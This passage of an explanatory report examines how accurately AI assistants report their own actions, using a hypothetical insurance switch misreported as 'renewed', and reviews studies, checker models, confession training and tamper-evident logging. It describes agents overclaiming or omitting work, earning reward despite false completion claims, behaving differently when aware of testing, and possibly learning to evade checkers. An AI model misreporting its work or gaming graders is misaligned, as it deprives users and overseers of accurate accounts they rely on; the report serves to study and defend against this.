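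Findings for later models are mixed. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models and more often follows system prompts that tell it to assert things it knows to be false. The company running an assistant writes the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, so this weakness would matter most if that company had an interest in a flattering report. Anthropic also reports in the card that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception.

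In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that testers found these models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. That should make reports easier to follow, but a clear report, such as "Renewed your home insurance and saved €84", can still be false.

Developers' tests are also harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2 reports signs in 43% of test transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether the effect makes the model look better or worse, or by how much. A low rate of false reports in such a test could therefore understate the rate in ordinary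 use.

It is also unclear whether agents' reports have improved over time. Yang and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' large analysis of coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems users raised. The reports may have become less accurate, or agents may have improved faster at everything else.

### Why agents misreport their work

Smyth and colleagues favour training as the explanation. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further by rewarding good results on tasks. If the grader sees mainly the final report, a convincing report earns the same reward as finishing the work and takes far less effort. A report that admits a gap may earn a lower reward than one that hides it.

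In a second version of this explanation, the grader need not make mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, training included no cases where the model reported work it hadn't done. Such cases would appear only later, on longer and more tedious tasks.

Some evidence suggests that training contributes to inaccurate reports. OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, but their reports still misled the reader in 93.6% of incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Pressure to appear successful may be present throughout training, as Smyth and colleagues suspect, or training on impossible tasks may have taught the models little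 about tasks they merely left unfinished. The study didn't test either explanation.

Compression is a simpler explanation. An agent that has to describe 59 actions in four claims will tend to report results, because readers usually want those, and it can easily present an intermediate step as a final outcome. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent had treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that something worked. In Anna's case, the agent could have shortened a successful payment and a lower price to "renewed" in the same way. But compression can't explain an explicit statement that the agent read every file, since omitting it would have made the report shorter.

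The third possible cause is loss of context. If compaction or a new session has removed an action from the model's input, the model can't report it. This is very unlikely to be the main cause in OverclaimBench, because the collections fit within the models' context limits. But it may help explain the subagent results, because a main agent that receives only a summary may not know which files its subagents skipped.

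Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that missing information is only part of the problem. Their system prompted small open models to review their own history when it detected a risk of a false report, and this reduced false reports of completion by 40.6% on average. So in many cases the models still had access to the evidence they needed. Loss of context could matter more for an assistant that works for months than it did in any of these tests.

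All three explanations could be true at once, and none requires the model to intend to deceive anyone. The remedies would differ, though. Better training could reduce overclaims, and a better template could prevent some omissions, but neither would restore an action that has disappeared from the model's input.

### Short reports and different tasks

Agents have to leave things out of their reports, since nobody wants a weekly summary with 59 entries. A provider could therefore fairly object to the one-in-eleven figure, which mostly reflects length. The objection is much weaker against OverclaimBench, where agents were told to state the scope of their review. A single clause, such as "I read 140 of the 240 proofs", would have made the report honest. Anna's assistant could have written, in 13 words instead of seven, "Bought a new policy from a different insurer. I haven't read its exclusions."

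Another fair objection is that reviewing files differs from shopping. A purchase usually produces a confirmation that goes directly into the model's input, so an agent has less reason to report a payment that never happened. Many errands also take only a few steps. The airline and shop tasks support this objection, since agents falsely reported success in about a tenth of all runs. Newer models may well do better.

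Other differences make the coding results look too favourable. Programmers can run the software, and many know how to read a log. The users that Yang and colleagues studied often discovered a false report because the program still didn't work. A user at home usually has no such test. For example, a problem with an insurance policy can go unnoticed until someone makes a claim.

Direct evidence is scarce partly because few suitable records exist. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for collections of records from agents that do other work. One collection included every click but nothing the agent had told the user, and they didn't process another in time. To measure how accurate a personal assistant's summaries are, researchers would need both the summaries and the logs, but real users' logs contain private mail.

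Until someone measures that, we have to judge each part of an errand by the test it most resembles. The September payment resembles the shop tasks, where agents reported most outcomes correctly. Reading long policy terms for a missing clause is much closer to OverclaimBench, and Anna's cover depended on that part of the work.

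## How well programs and people can check a report

If Anna has both the weekly summary and the September log, she can compare them herself or have a program do it. The method is the same either way:

1. Split the report into separate claims. "Renewed your home insurance and saved €84" contains two, one about an action and one about its result.
2. Look for the log entries that each claim could refer to.
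3. Judge whether those entries support the claim.
4. Flag every claim that has no matching entry or that the entries don't support.

### What a match can show

In their study of coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried simple rules first. If a claim named a file or a command, their program matched it to the first log entry that contained that name. The program accepted a claim that the agent had left something alone if it found no log entry of the agent touching that thing. The rules settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the others.

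A program can find the relevant part of the log by matching words, but this doesn't establish whether the report describes the action correctly. "Renewed your home insurance" shares words with the assistant's first search for home policies, so a program that only matched words would accept the claim. To detect that the assistant had switched insurers instead, the program would have to compare the insurer's name on the old policy with the name on the new one.

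"I sent the form" is easy to check because it describes one tool call, and the result of that call shows whether the form was sent. "You are now covered" is harder to check because it describes an outcome, and sending an application doesn't make anyone insured. The checker needs a later entry that verified the outcome, such as the insurer's confirmation with a start date. If the claim is that Anna is covered against floods, the checker also needs the terms of the new policy.

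In the coding reports, 32% of the claims were about outcomes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each of these claims to the action that verified it, and marking any that have no such action in the log. Totals can be just as hard to confirm. One agent reported that it had "added 62 new tests", but its log contained only a handful of edits, and nothing in the session established the number.

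### Two model judges with very different results

To test their model judge, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a human coder check 99 of the agent's claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The coder found 36% of the claims supported, while the model had accepted 67%. The coder and the model disagreed on 44 claims, and the model had accepted 37 of those.

The two agreed on 56% of the claims, but they would have agreed on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

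kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each of them accepted a claim, chance alone would produce 45.5% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ 0.545, or 0.185. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Yang and colleagues got much better results with FaithDetector, a checker that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for the kinds of false claim they had found in earlier cases. They compared it with the same model given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims. Their main measure was macro-F1, which averages a checker's F1 scores for false claims and true claims, so a checker can't do well just by accepting everything. The F1 score for false claims combines the share of them that the checker flags with the share of its flags that are right.

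The two papers use different measures, but both give enough figures to calculate the missing ones:

| | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge | Plain request to GPT-6 Astra | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or false claims in the test | 63 of 99 | 484 of 2,356 | 484 of 2,356 |
| Share of these that it flagged | 41% | 60% | 87% |
| Share of its flags that were right | 79% | 79% | 91% |
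| Macro-F1 | 55.5% | 80.4% | 93.1% |
| Kappa | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The difference in models probably explains a good part of the gap. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. GPT-6 Astra did far better even with the plain request, so FaithDetector's special instructions can't explain the whole difference.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. The 99 claims were ones that the matching rules couldn't place, so the easy cases were already gone. Many were also ambiguous. In an earlier round that allowed the answer "partial", the coder gave it 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested claims of every kind and left out those they couldn't resolve.

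The labels also followed different standards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether an action in the log supported the claim, whereas Yang and colleagues didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't tested it. In one of their cases, an agent reported that an installation had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, and the installation had succeeded. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file. They also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its score.

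Finally, Haiku chose from a list of candidate actions, while both GPT-6 Astra checkers could read the conversation and tool records that preceded the report. But access to more of the record doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues gave two older models the final answer alone, with the last 30% of the record, or with all of it. They measured how often each model would rate a randomly chosen false report as riskier than a randomly chosen faithful one. With the full record, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 76% to 84% on one set of reports, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 79% to 72% on another. Xu and colleagues suspect that irrelevant steps distracted GPT-4o-mini.

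Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Providers can most safely assume that a strong model with the full record can check most claims about coding work, and that a cheap model may mainly reassure the user.

Even a good checker's alarms are often wrong if false claims are rare. Suppose 1% of an assistant's claims were false and FaithDetector performed as well on errands as it did on code. Out of 10,000 claims, it would flag 87 of the 100 false ones and about 222 of the true ones, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be wrong. Most people could tolerate this, because a user who receives two claims a week would see only about three alarms a year, one of them justified.

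### Finding what the report leaves out

To find omissions, the checker has to start from the log instead of the report. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on a task of this kind, using 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions. Each model saw only what had happened before the objection and had to identify the decision the user should verify. In one example, the agent's cleanup of a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

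The models scored an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given the raw record. Grouping each request with the actions and responses that followed it raised the average to 0.47. The best score was 0.52.

These scores are much lower than FaithDetector's, although the measures aren't directly comparable. The task is also harder, because the model has to predict what a particular person will care about. Anna, for example, had never told her assistant that she wanted flood cover. A checker could notice that the new policy lacked something only by comparing its terms with the old policy's, and her assistant had never loaded the page with the exclusions.

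### Attaching the evidence to each claim

Checking gets easier if each claim comes with its evidence. EC-Agent, a system described in *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026), gives each claim a receipt that points to a passage in the tool record. The receipt contains the quoted passage, its position and a hash (a short code calculated from the text). If someone changes the text, the code no longer matches.

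*LEDGER* (2026) links claims to evidence after the agent finishes, so that a person can review them. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), such links can show whether evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither, whereas a plain log only lists events in order. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a 4.2-point gain in accuracy when the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. A reviewer could call up only the unsupported and contradicted claims without reading every step.

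A receipt proves that a passage exists, but not that the claim follows from it. For example, Anna's assistant could have attached the genuine, unaltered payment confirmation to the false claim "Renewed your home insurance".

A reader who sees a claim next to its evidence has a better chance of noticing when the evidence doesn't support it. One agent studied by Yang and colleagues reported "All clean" after running a program that checks code for faults. The output it had kept was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That line shows that the program ran, but not that it found no faults, and a later check did find one. Yang and colleagues want reports to show such lines next to the claim and to state what the agent hasn't verified. They note that nobody has yet tested whether this would change readers' decisions.

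### Training models to admit faults

Users would need fewer checks if models reported their own failures, but training can fail to reward this. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips. In two runs, the tool rejected the delivery because the agent didn't have permission yet. The agent admitted the error in one run, but in the other it claimed to have "prepared and delivered the bundle". Both runs earned full marks because the grading program checked only the final state. Smyth and colleagues point out that training often gives a whole run a single reward at the end, which makes this kind of mistake easy.

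OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately. After its answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer.

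OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in half of its answers, for example, it would have left 8.8% of that misbehaviour unconfessed.

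Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the method works because admitting a fault is usually easier than defending a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so that tricking the grader earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also succeed half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the grader recognises it more than half the time. This is likely because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

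In an OpenAI experiment that supports this, the model had to write sentences of a set length for a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. The grader became worse at judging the answers but better at judging the confessions, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure.

The method is weakest in cases like Anna's. In most of the failures that went unconfessed, the model was confused or hadn't detected its mistake. An assistant that never opened the page of exclusions may not detect that it has anything to confess. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly and still miss a problem nobody thought to ask about. A confession could help Anna if its list of implicit instructions included keeping the same cover. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept,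 and the published tests didn't involve buying insurance.

Other researchers have looked for alternatives. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest behaviour into an add-on that stays off while the model does its main work, so training the add-on can't make that work worse. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. Its experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics. Honesty may not last, however, since the subtitle of *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) calls failure disclosure "unstable under reinforcement learning".

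Asking a model to be honest also helps. When Xu and colleagues told two small models to report failures and limitations, false reports of completion fell from 58% to 38% for one and from 74% to 33% for the other. Adding their review system cut the rates further, to 14% and 10%. That system estimates the risk of a false report from the model's internal activity, so Anna would depend on a provider with access to that activity.

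A provider could go further and train its model against a checker like FaithDetector. Yang and colleagues warn that this might teach the model to evade the checker. It could also teach the model to withdraw or hedge true claims, which would make reports safer but less useful.

### What a second model adds

A second model could check the summary or write it from the log. If its input is only the log, without the first model's plan, notes or earlier summaries, it is less likely to repeat a mistake from them. This helps when the assistant has wrongly saved "renewed" to its memory.

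How much a second check adds depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. FaithDetector missed 13% of the false claims. If another checker missed the same share independently, 1.7% would get past both. If it missed exactly the same claims, 13% would still get past both.

A model that checks a report may well make some of the same errors as the agent that wrote it. Research has found that model judges tend to favour text from their own model family. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge belonged to the same family as most of the agents it assessed, and it was far too lenient. They planned a comparison with an unrelated model but didn't run it, so self-preference is only a possible cause. Models from different companies may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same text. Both might accept "renewed", for example. If the log is incomplete, both models will also be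 missing the same information.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns about systems that act and then write their own explanation, validation and statement of confidence. But Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model may have access to internal information about its earlier answer that an outside judge lacks, so it could be better at revealing a shortcut. An outside judge is better placed to catch a mistake the model never noticed.

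Some checks don't need a language model. An ordinary program can compare the insurers' names, add up the payments and test whether the assistant opened every page of the terms. The program will make mistakes too, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same ones a language model makes.

### How people read the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check an agent that uses a web browser. Such an agent is more like Anna's assistant than a coding agent is. The paper's three studies had twelve participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

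The first study used the agent's normal display, with a list of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's record that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

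The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three designs, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' comments help to explain why the flowchart did badly, as many accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

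In the third study, the researchers combined the best features in a new interface and tested it against the old one. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of just two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the whole gain came from participants accepting two more correct answers with the new one.

The new interface did save time. Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 before. But among participants who missed an error, confidence in the wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The interface may have encouraged this by putting a green tick next to each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. A history that put a green tick next to "home insurance renewed" could have the same effect on Anna.

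The study had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. At home, people would probably put in less effort.

Experienced users take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Few watched the agents at work. When they reviewed the results, many treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, relied on passing tests, or skimmed the output for anything odd. Some trusted the agent more when they didn't know the subject. One developer was reassured when two different agents gave similar answers to the same prompt, but this is good evidence only if the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake.

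Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations, which is reasonable, since nobody can read everything. One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. But trusting the plan is risky, because when agents have departed furthest from it, their reports resemble the plan more than the work. Trusting agents in unfamiliar areas is a bigger problem for ordinary users, who often delegate an errand because they don't understand the subject, such as insurance.

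Attention also fades during a task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent. All four were attentive while planning, but some looked away while the agent worked, and afterwards they mostly checked whether the result looked right. None could say how many functions the finished program had, and only two could explain what the first function did. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but the pattern fits the interviews.

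People who make an access request get even more material and less guidance. In *Pursuing Usable and Useful Data Downloads Under GDPR/CCPA Access Rights via Co-Design* (2021), Sophie Veys and colleagues showed 42 people in focus groups the data downloads that six companies offered. Most thought the downloads needed improvement, and they wanted better ways to filter, visualise and summarise the data. The researchers collected reactions and ideas but didn't test whether people could find an error. Someone who receives several thousand log entries has good reason to want a summary, but relying on one means trusting whoever writes it.

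### When a summary is enough

A user can rely on a summary without checking it if a mistake would soon be obvious and easy to undo. If the assistant reports that it has drafted a reply, Anna will see the draft before she sends it, and if it reports that it has moved a dentist's appointment, she can correct the calendar. Such a report may be no more accurate than any other, but an error in it would do her little harm.

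A program needs to check claims about payments, messages, cancellations and totals before the provider delivers the report. It can check every such claim because the log should contain a matching entry for each. If the report claims an outcome, such as "you are now covered", the program should require a log entry showing that the outcome was verified. Without one, it should change the sentence to what the log supports, such as "I sent the application".

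Anna needs to see the entry itself when an action is costly or hard to reverse, affects other people, or depends on a preference she never stated. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating human attention on similar cases, before the action where possible, because people who have to approve everything stop paying attention. Under this approach, the assistant would have shown Anna the exclusions in both policies in September, in the insurers' own words, before cancelling the old policy.

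## What a faithful and usable action history would contain

To show Anna the right entry at the right moment, the provider's software must first have recorded the action in enough detail for her to judge it. A bare list of tool calls would show the payment to the new insurer, but not why the assistant was looking for insurance or that it had read only the first page of the terms.

### Fields that answer Anna's questions

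The questions Anna had after the insurer refused her claim can serve as a specification:

| Field | What the software records | What Anna learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When each call started and finished | What the assistant did, and in what order |
| Instruction | The message, standing task or outside event that started the work | Why it acted that day |
| Permission relied on | The setting or approval that allowed the call, in its wording at the time | What allowed it to buy one contract and cancel another |
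| Memory entry used | The exact text of each saved note the model received, and where the note came from | Which note it used, and which remark lay behind it |
| Data read | Each document and page that reached the model | Whether it opened the exclusions before it paid |
| Data sent | The recipient, the message and the attachments | What each insurer received |
| Tool call | The tool and its main settings | That it bought a policy and didn't renew one |
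| Result | The reply, including any error message | Whether the purchase went through |
| Outcome check | The later step that confirmed the outcome, or "none" | Whether anything verified her cover |
| Cost | The price, the price it replaced, and any commission | What the €84 compares |
| Undoing it | Whether she can reverse the action, and until when | What she can still do |
| Model version | The model and the software around it | Which system acted, and whether the provider can rerun the session |
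| Subagent | Any other agent that did the step, and who runs it | Whom else she has to ask |

The software can fill in most of these fields itself, but the instruction can be harder to record because nobody may have typed one. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task can start at a set time or in response to activity in a connected app, such as an incoming message. An assistant might start work because a stranger sent an email, and the entry should identify that email. The permission field needs the wording that applied when the agent acted, because users change their settings. Dots users, for example, can set Custom Rules, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists under its rules for taking action.

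The outcome check and the deadline for undoing an action take more work, because the software has to look beyond the payment confirmation. The deadline depends on the law and the contract. EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an insurance contract concluded online, so Anna could have withdrawn from a 15 September purchase until the 29th. The software could copy this date from the insurer's confirmation. If it can't find a date, it should write "unknown" rather than let the model guess.

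Failed and refused actions need entries too. If the log contained only successful calls, an assistant that never tried to open page 6 would look the same as one that tried and got an error. Anna would also want to know if the assistant had first tried to buy a policy above her spending limit and the software had blocked the payment, before she left the permission on.

Changes to memory are also actions, even if they affect nobody outside the system at the time. Each one needs an entry with the old text, the new text and the source. In Anna's case, the entries would cover the July note on cheaper premiums and the October change that attributed the assistant's decision to her. She could then see what her profile contained on 15 September, even if the provider has rewritten it several times since.

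For each company that received her data, the entry should also give a contact address for access requests.

### The September purchase as one entry

With these fields, the log entry for the purchase might look like this. The details are invented, and Insurer A is the one that got the contract.

| Field | Entry 31 |
|---|---|
| Time | 15 September 2026, 10:42:07 to 10:42:09 |
| Instruction | No message from Anna that day; standing task of 12 June, "Keep an eye on the household bills" |
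| Permission relied on | "May buy and cancel contracts without asking", switched on 12 June; no separate approval |
| Memory entry used | "User prefers cheaper insurance premiums", saved 14 July after the message "My home insurance has gone up again" |
| Data read | Claims history from her mail; quotes from Insurers A and B; page 1 of 8 of Insurer A's terms; last year's bill, but not the old policy |
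| Data sent | Name, address and card details to Insurer A; for the claims history, see entry 22 (Insurer A) and entry 23 (Insurer B) |
| Tool call | Submit the order form on Insurer A's website: home policy, 12 months |
| Result | Payment accepted, policy issued, cover starts 1 October |
| Outcome check | Start date confirmed by email (entry 32); comparison with the old cover: none |
| Cost | €228; last year's premium was €312; commission: none |
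| Undoing it | Anna can withdraw until 29 September; for the cancellation of the old policy, see entry 33 |
| Model version | Model 4.2, assistant software 11.3 |
| Subagent | None |

Nobody would want to read forty of these every week. The line Anna sees first could be:

*New home insurer: €228, €84 less than last year. Read 1 of 8 pages of the terms. You can withdraw until 29 September.*

An ordinary program could assemble that line from the cost, data and deadline fields. The line doesn't mention floods because the assistant never read the page that excludes them, so the log contains nothing about the exclusion. But Anna can see from the line that something is unread and how long she has to deal with it. If the weekly summary arrived on Sunday 20 September, she would have had nine days.

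### Existing proposals and what they leave out

Proposals to log what AI agents do predate the current products. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three measures: identifiers that tell other parties which agent they are dealing with, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They noted that more detailed logs are more informative but intrude more on users. Their paper was about governance and didn't define a log format. They focused on what companies and authorities could learn about agents, and treated a user's own access to the log as a side issue.

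Two more recent proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one. A draft expires after six months unless its author updates it, and the IETF warns against citing drafts as anything but work in progress.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) comes closer to a ready-made format. Every record has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's version, the type of action and its outcome. Optional fields include the model, the cost and the reasons for a refusal. If the software blocks an action or passes it to a human, it has to write the record before the action would have run, so that the log can serve as proof that a check took place. Handing work to another agent has its own type of record.

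To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and allows only hashes (short codes) of them. In the draft's sample log, an agent transfers £500. A reader can learn the amount, the model and the fact that the agent considered two alternatives, but not who received the money or what the alternatives were. Anna likewise couldn't read the outgoing email in the log, though if she got a copy from an insurer, she could in principle check it against the hash. A company may keep the full text in a separate system, but the draft doesn't require it to.

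The draft also has no field for the saved note behind an action or for undoing it. Its outcome "success" means that the action completed as intended, so the purchase from the wrong kind of insurer would count as a success. Some fields also depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in. One sample record is labeled as written before the action but, probably by mistake, includes the 145 milliseconds the action took.

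Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, are more concerned with tasks that pass through several companies. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents went wrong. Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own part and attach a shared identifier, so that somebody can later put the records in order.

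The draft's first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* from May, defines four types of record, which cover conversations with the user, actions, delegation of authority to another agent, and changes to an agent's permissions. The last type would help Anna most, because a series of these records would show what her assistant was allowed to do on 15 September. The sample record for this type shows an agent with read-only access to a calendar gaining write access, along with the time and the user's approval.

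Each sample action also refers to the conversation that prompted it. For Anna's purchase, that would have to be the standing task from June. None of the four types fits the step in between, when the assistant turned a complaint into a preference.

Neither draft is a standard. The IETF lists the first version of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* as an individual submission, with no IETF group behind it, and the current version of the auditing architecture has the same status. Kühlewind, Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle requested a session to form a working group, in a proposal called *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. Kühlewind and Birkholz have continued without a group, updating their draft in September.

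OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is much more widely used. It gives programmers common names for the data their software records while it runs, mainly to help them find faults and slow steps. Its conventions for generative AI cover the model, the tool, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and any error, and they link each step to the one that started it. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as under development. Recording the content of tool calls was optional, and there was no standard field for the user's permission or for a deadline to undo something. The conventions are better suited to helping an engineer find out why a purchase was slow than to showing a user why the agent made it.

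| Proposal | Standing | What Anna could learn | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Research paper from 2024 | That a log should exist, and which agent acted | The fields themselves |
| Sharif | Individual draft | Order, timing, refusals, cost, later changes to the log | Readable content, the saved note, how to undo the purchase |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft | Which company's agent did what, and with what permission | The saved note, whether anyone checked her cover |
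| OpenTelemetry | Widely used project; AI conventions under development in 2025 | Which model and tools ran, and what failed | Permission, the saved note, protection against later changes |

A provider could combine them, taking the order and hashes from Sharif, the permission records from Kühlewind and Birkholz, and the tools for collecting and sending data from OpenTelemetry, which many companies already run. The provider would still have to add fields for memory, undoing actions and outcome checks.

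### How a hash chain reveals changes

The provider holds the log, so it can also edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A good hash function always gives the same code for the same text, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with that code. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the text of entry i, h(i) is its code, and H is the hash function. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, whose codes have 64 characters. The codes below are invented and have only four characters, and the chain starts from 0000.

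| i | Entry r(i) | Calculation | Code h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:36, sent claims history to Insurer A | H(0000, r(1)) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:37, sent claims history to Insurer B | H(7c1e, r(2)) | b90a |
| 3 | 10:42, paid Insurer A €228 | H(b90a, r(3)) | 42f7 |

Suppose the provider later changes entry 2 to "asked Insurer B for a quote" but leaves the codes unchanged. Anyone who checks the log will detect the edit, because the code calculated from 7c1e and the changed text is e35d instead of b90a.

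If the provider replaces b90a with e35d, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because e35d and the payment entry give 1a86, not 42f7. If the provider then replaces 42f7 with 1a86, the chain runs 7c1e, e35d, 1a86, and every code matches its calculation. Whoever keeps the log can do this in a fraction of a second, and a checker who has only the log will find nothing wrong.

The rewrite fails if somebody else saved 42f7 in September, because changing any of the three entries would have changed that code. Anyone holding 42f7 can also tell whether the provider has dropped the last entry, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. A copy of 7c1e wouldn't expose the rewrite, because that code comes before the altered entry and stays the same.

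A copy does not help if the software failed to record an event or if it wrote a false entry in the first place. If the software had never logged the mailing to Insurer B, the payment would follow the mailing to Insurer A in the log, and the chain would be just as consistent.

Removing an entry on request breaks the chain in the same way as tampering. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", which keeps the entry's number, time and hash and destroys the rest. A checker then accepts the stored hash without recalculating it. But a provider could delete an embarrassing entry by labelling it as an erasure request, and Anna would see only that something used to be there. It seems safer to keep private text outside the chain and put only its hash in the entry, so that the provider can delete an email's text without breaking the chain.

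### Receipts that the provider doesn't control

The simplest receipt is the latest code, printed at the bottom of the weekly summary. It costs the provider almost nothing, and Anna can ignore it unless there is a dispute. Her assistant can probably delete mail, so a second address that it can't reach, or a file on her phone, would be a better place to keep the code than her own inbox.

Most people won't bother to keep codes themselves, so outside parties should hold them as well. A time-stamping service can sign a code together with the date. A transparency log is a public or shared list that its operator can only add to. The May version of the auditing architecture recommends one for consequential actions. The operator issues a receipt for each new item, and anyone holding the receipt can prove that the item existed when the receipt was issued. Because the latest code covers everything before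 it, one receipt per session or per day is enough.

Receipts from the other side of a transaction can reveal actions missing from the log, which codes can't. If Insurer B automatically confirmed to Anna, "We received your claims history, three attachments", she could compare the confirmation with her provider's log and discover a mailing that wasn't recorded there. The architecture treats the agent as untrusted and the store of records as only partly trusted, so it relies on this kind of cross-check. Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that it fails if the other company refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

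| Protection | Reveals a simple edit | Reveals a rebuilt chain | Reveals an unrecorded event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Yes | No | No |
| Chain, with a later code held by the user or an outside party | Yes | Yes, up to the entry that code covers | No |
| Receipts from insurers, shops and banks | For their own dealings | For their own dealings | Yes, if they recorded it |

Who writes the log also matters. Sharif accepts logs that the agent writes about itself only at the lowest levels of trust. Above those, he argues that separate software should write them because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". The software has no such incentive, but the same provider may run both the agent and the recorder, and that provider may have a strong one. An appendix to the draft handles this better by recommending a second copy that nobody can edit, held by someone other than the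 company that runs the agent and regularly compared with the first.

For a personal assistant, that someone could be a consumer organisation or the provider's insurer. Kühlewind and Birkholz's September version adds a less demanding option, in which each agent sends its records to the other party's agent over the connection they already share. Anna's insurer would then hold a copy of the provider's record of the purchase, and the provider would hold a copy of the insurer's.

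### What Anna would see first

Even a complete and tamper-evident log is useless to Anna if the important entries are hard to find. A layered display would start with exceptions and with actions that are costly or impossible to undo. Below those would come ordinary summary lines, and below each line the entries it summarises. Anna's page for that week in September might start like this:

**Check these**

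- New home insurer: €228, €84 less than last year. Read 1 of 8 pages of the terms. You can withdraw until 29 September. *(Entry 31)*
- Cancelled your old home policy. The assistant can't undo this. *(Entry 33)*
- Sent your claims history to two insurers, including one you have no contract with. *(Entries 22 and 23)*

**Not verified**

- Whether the new policy covers everything the old one did.

**Also done**

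- Moved one appointment, paid two bills, filed 61 emails. *(64 entries)*

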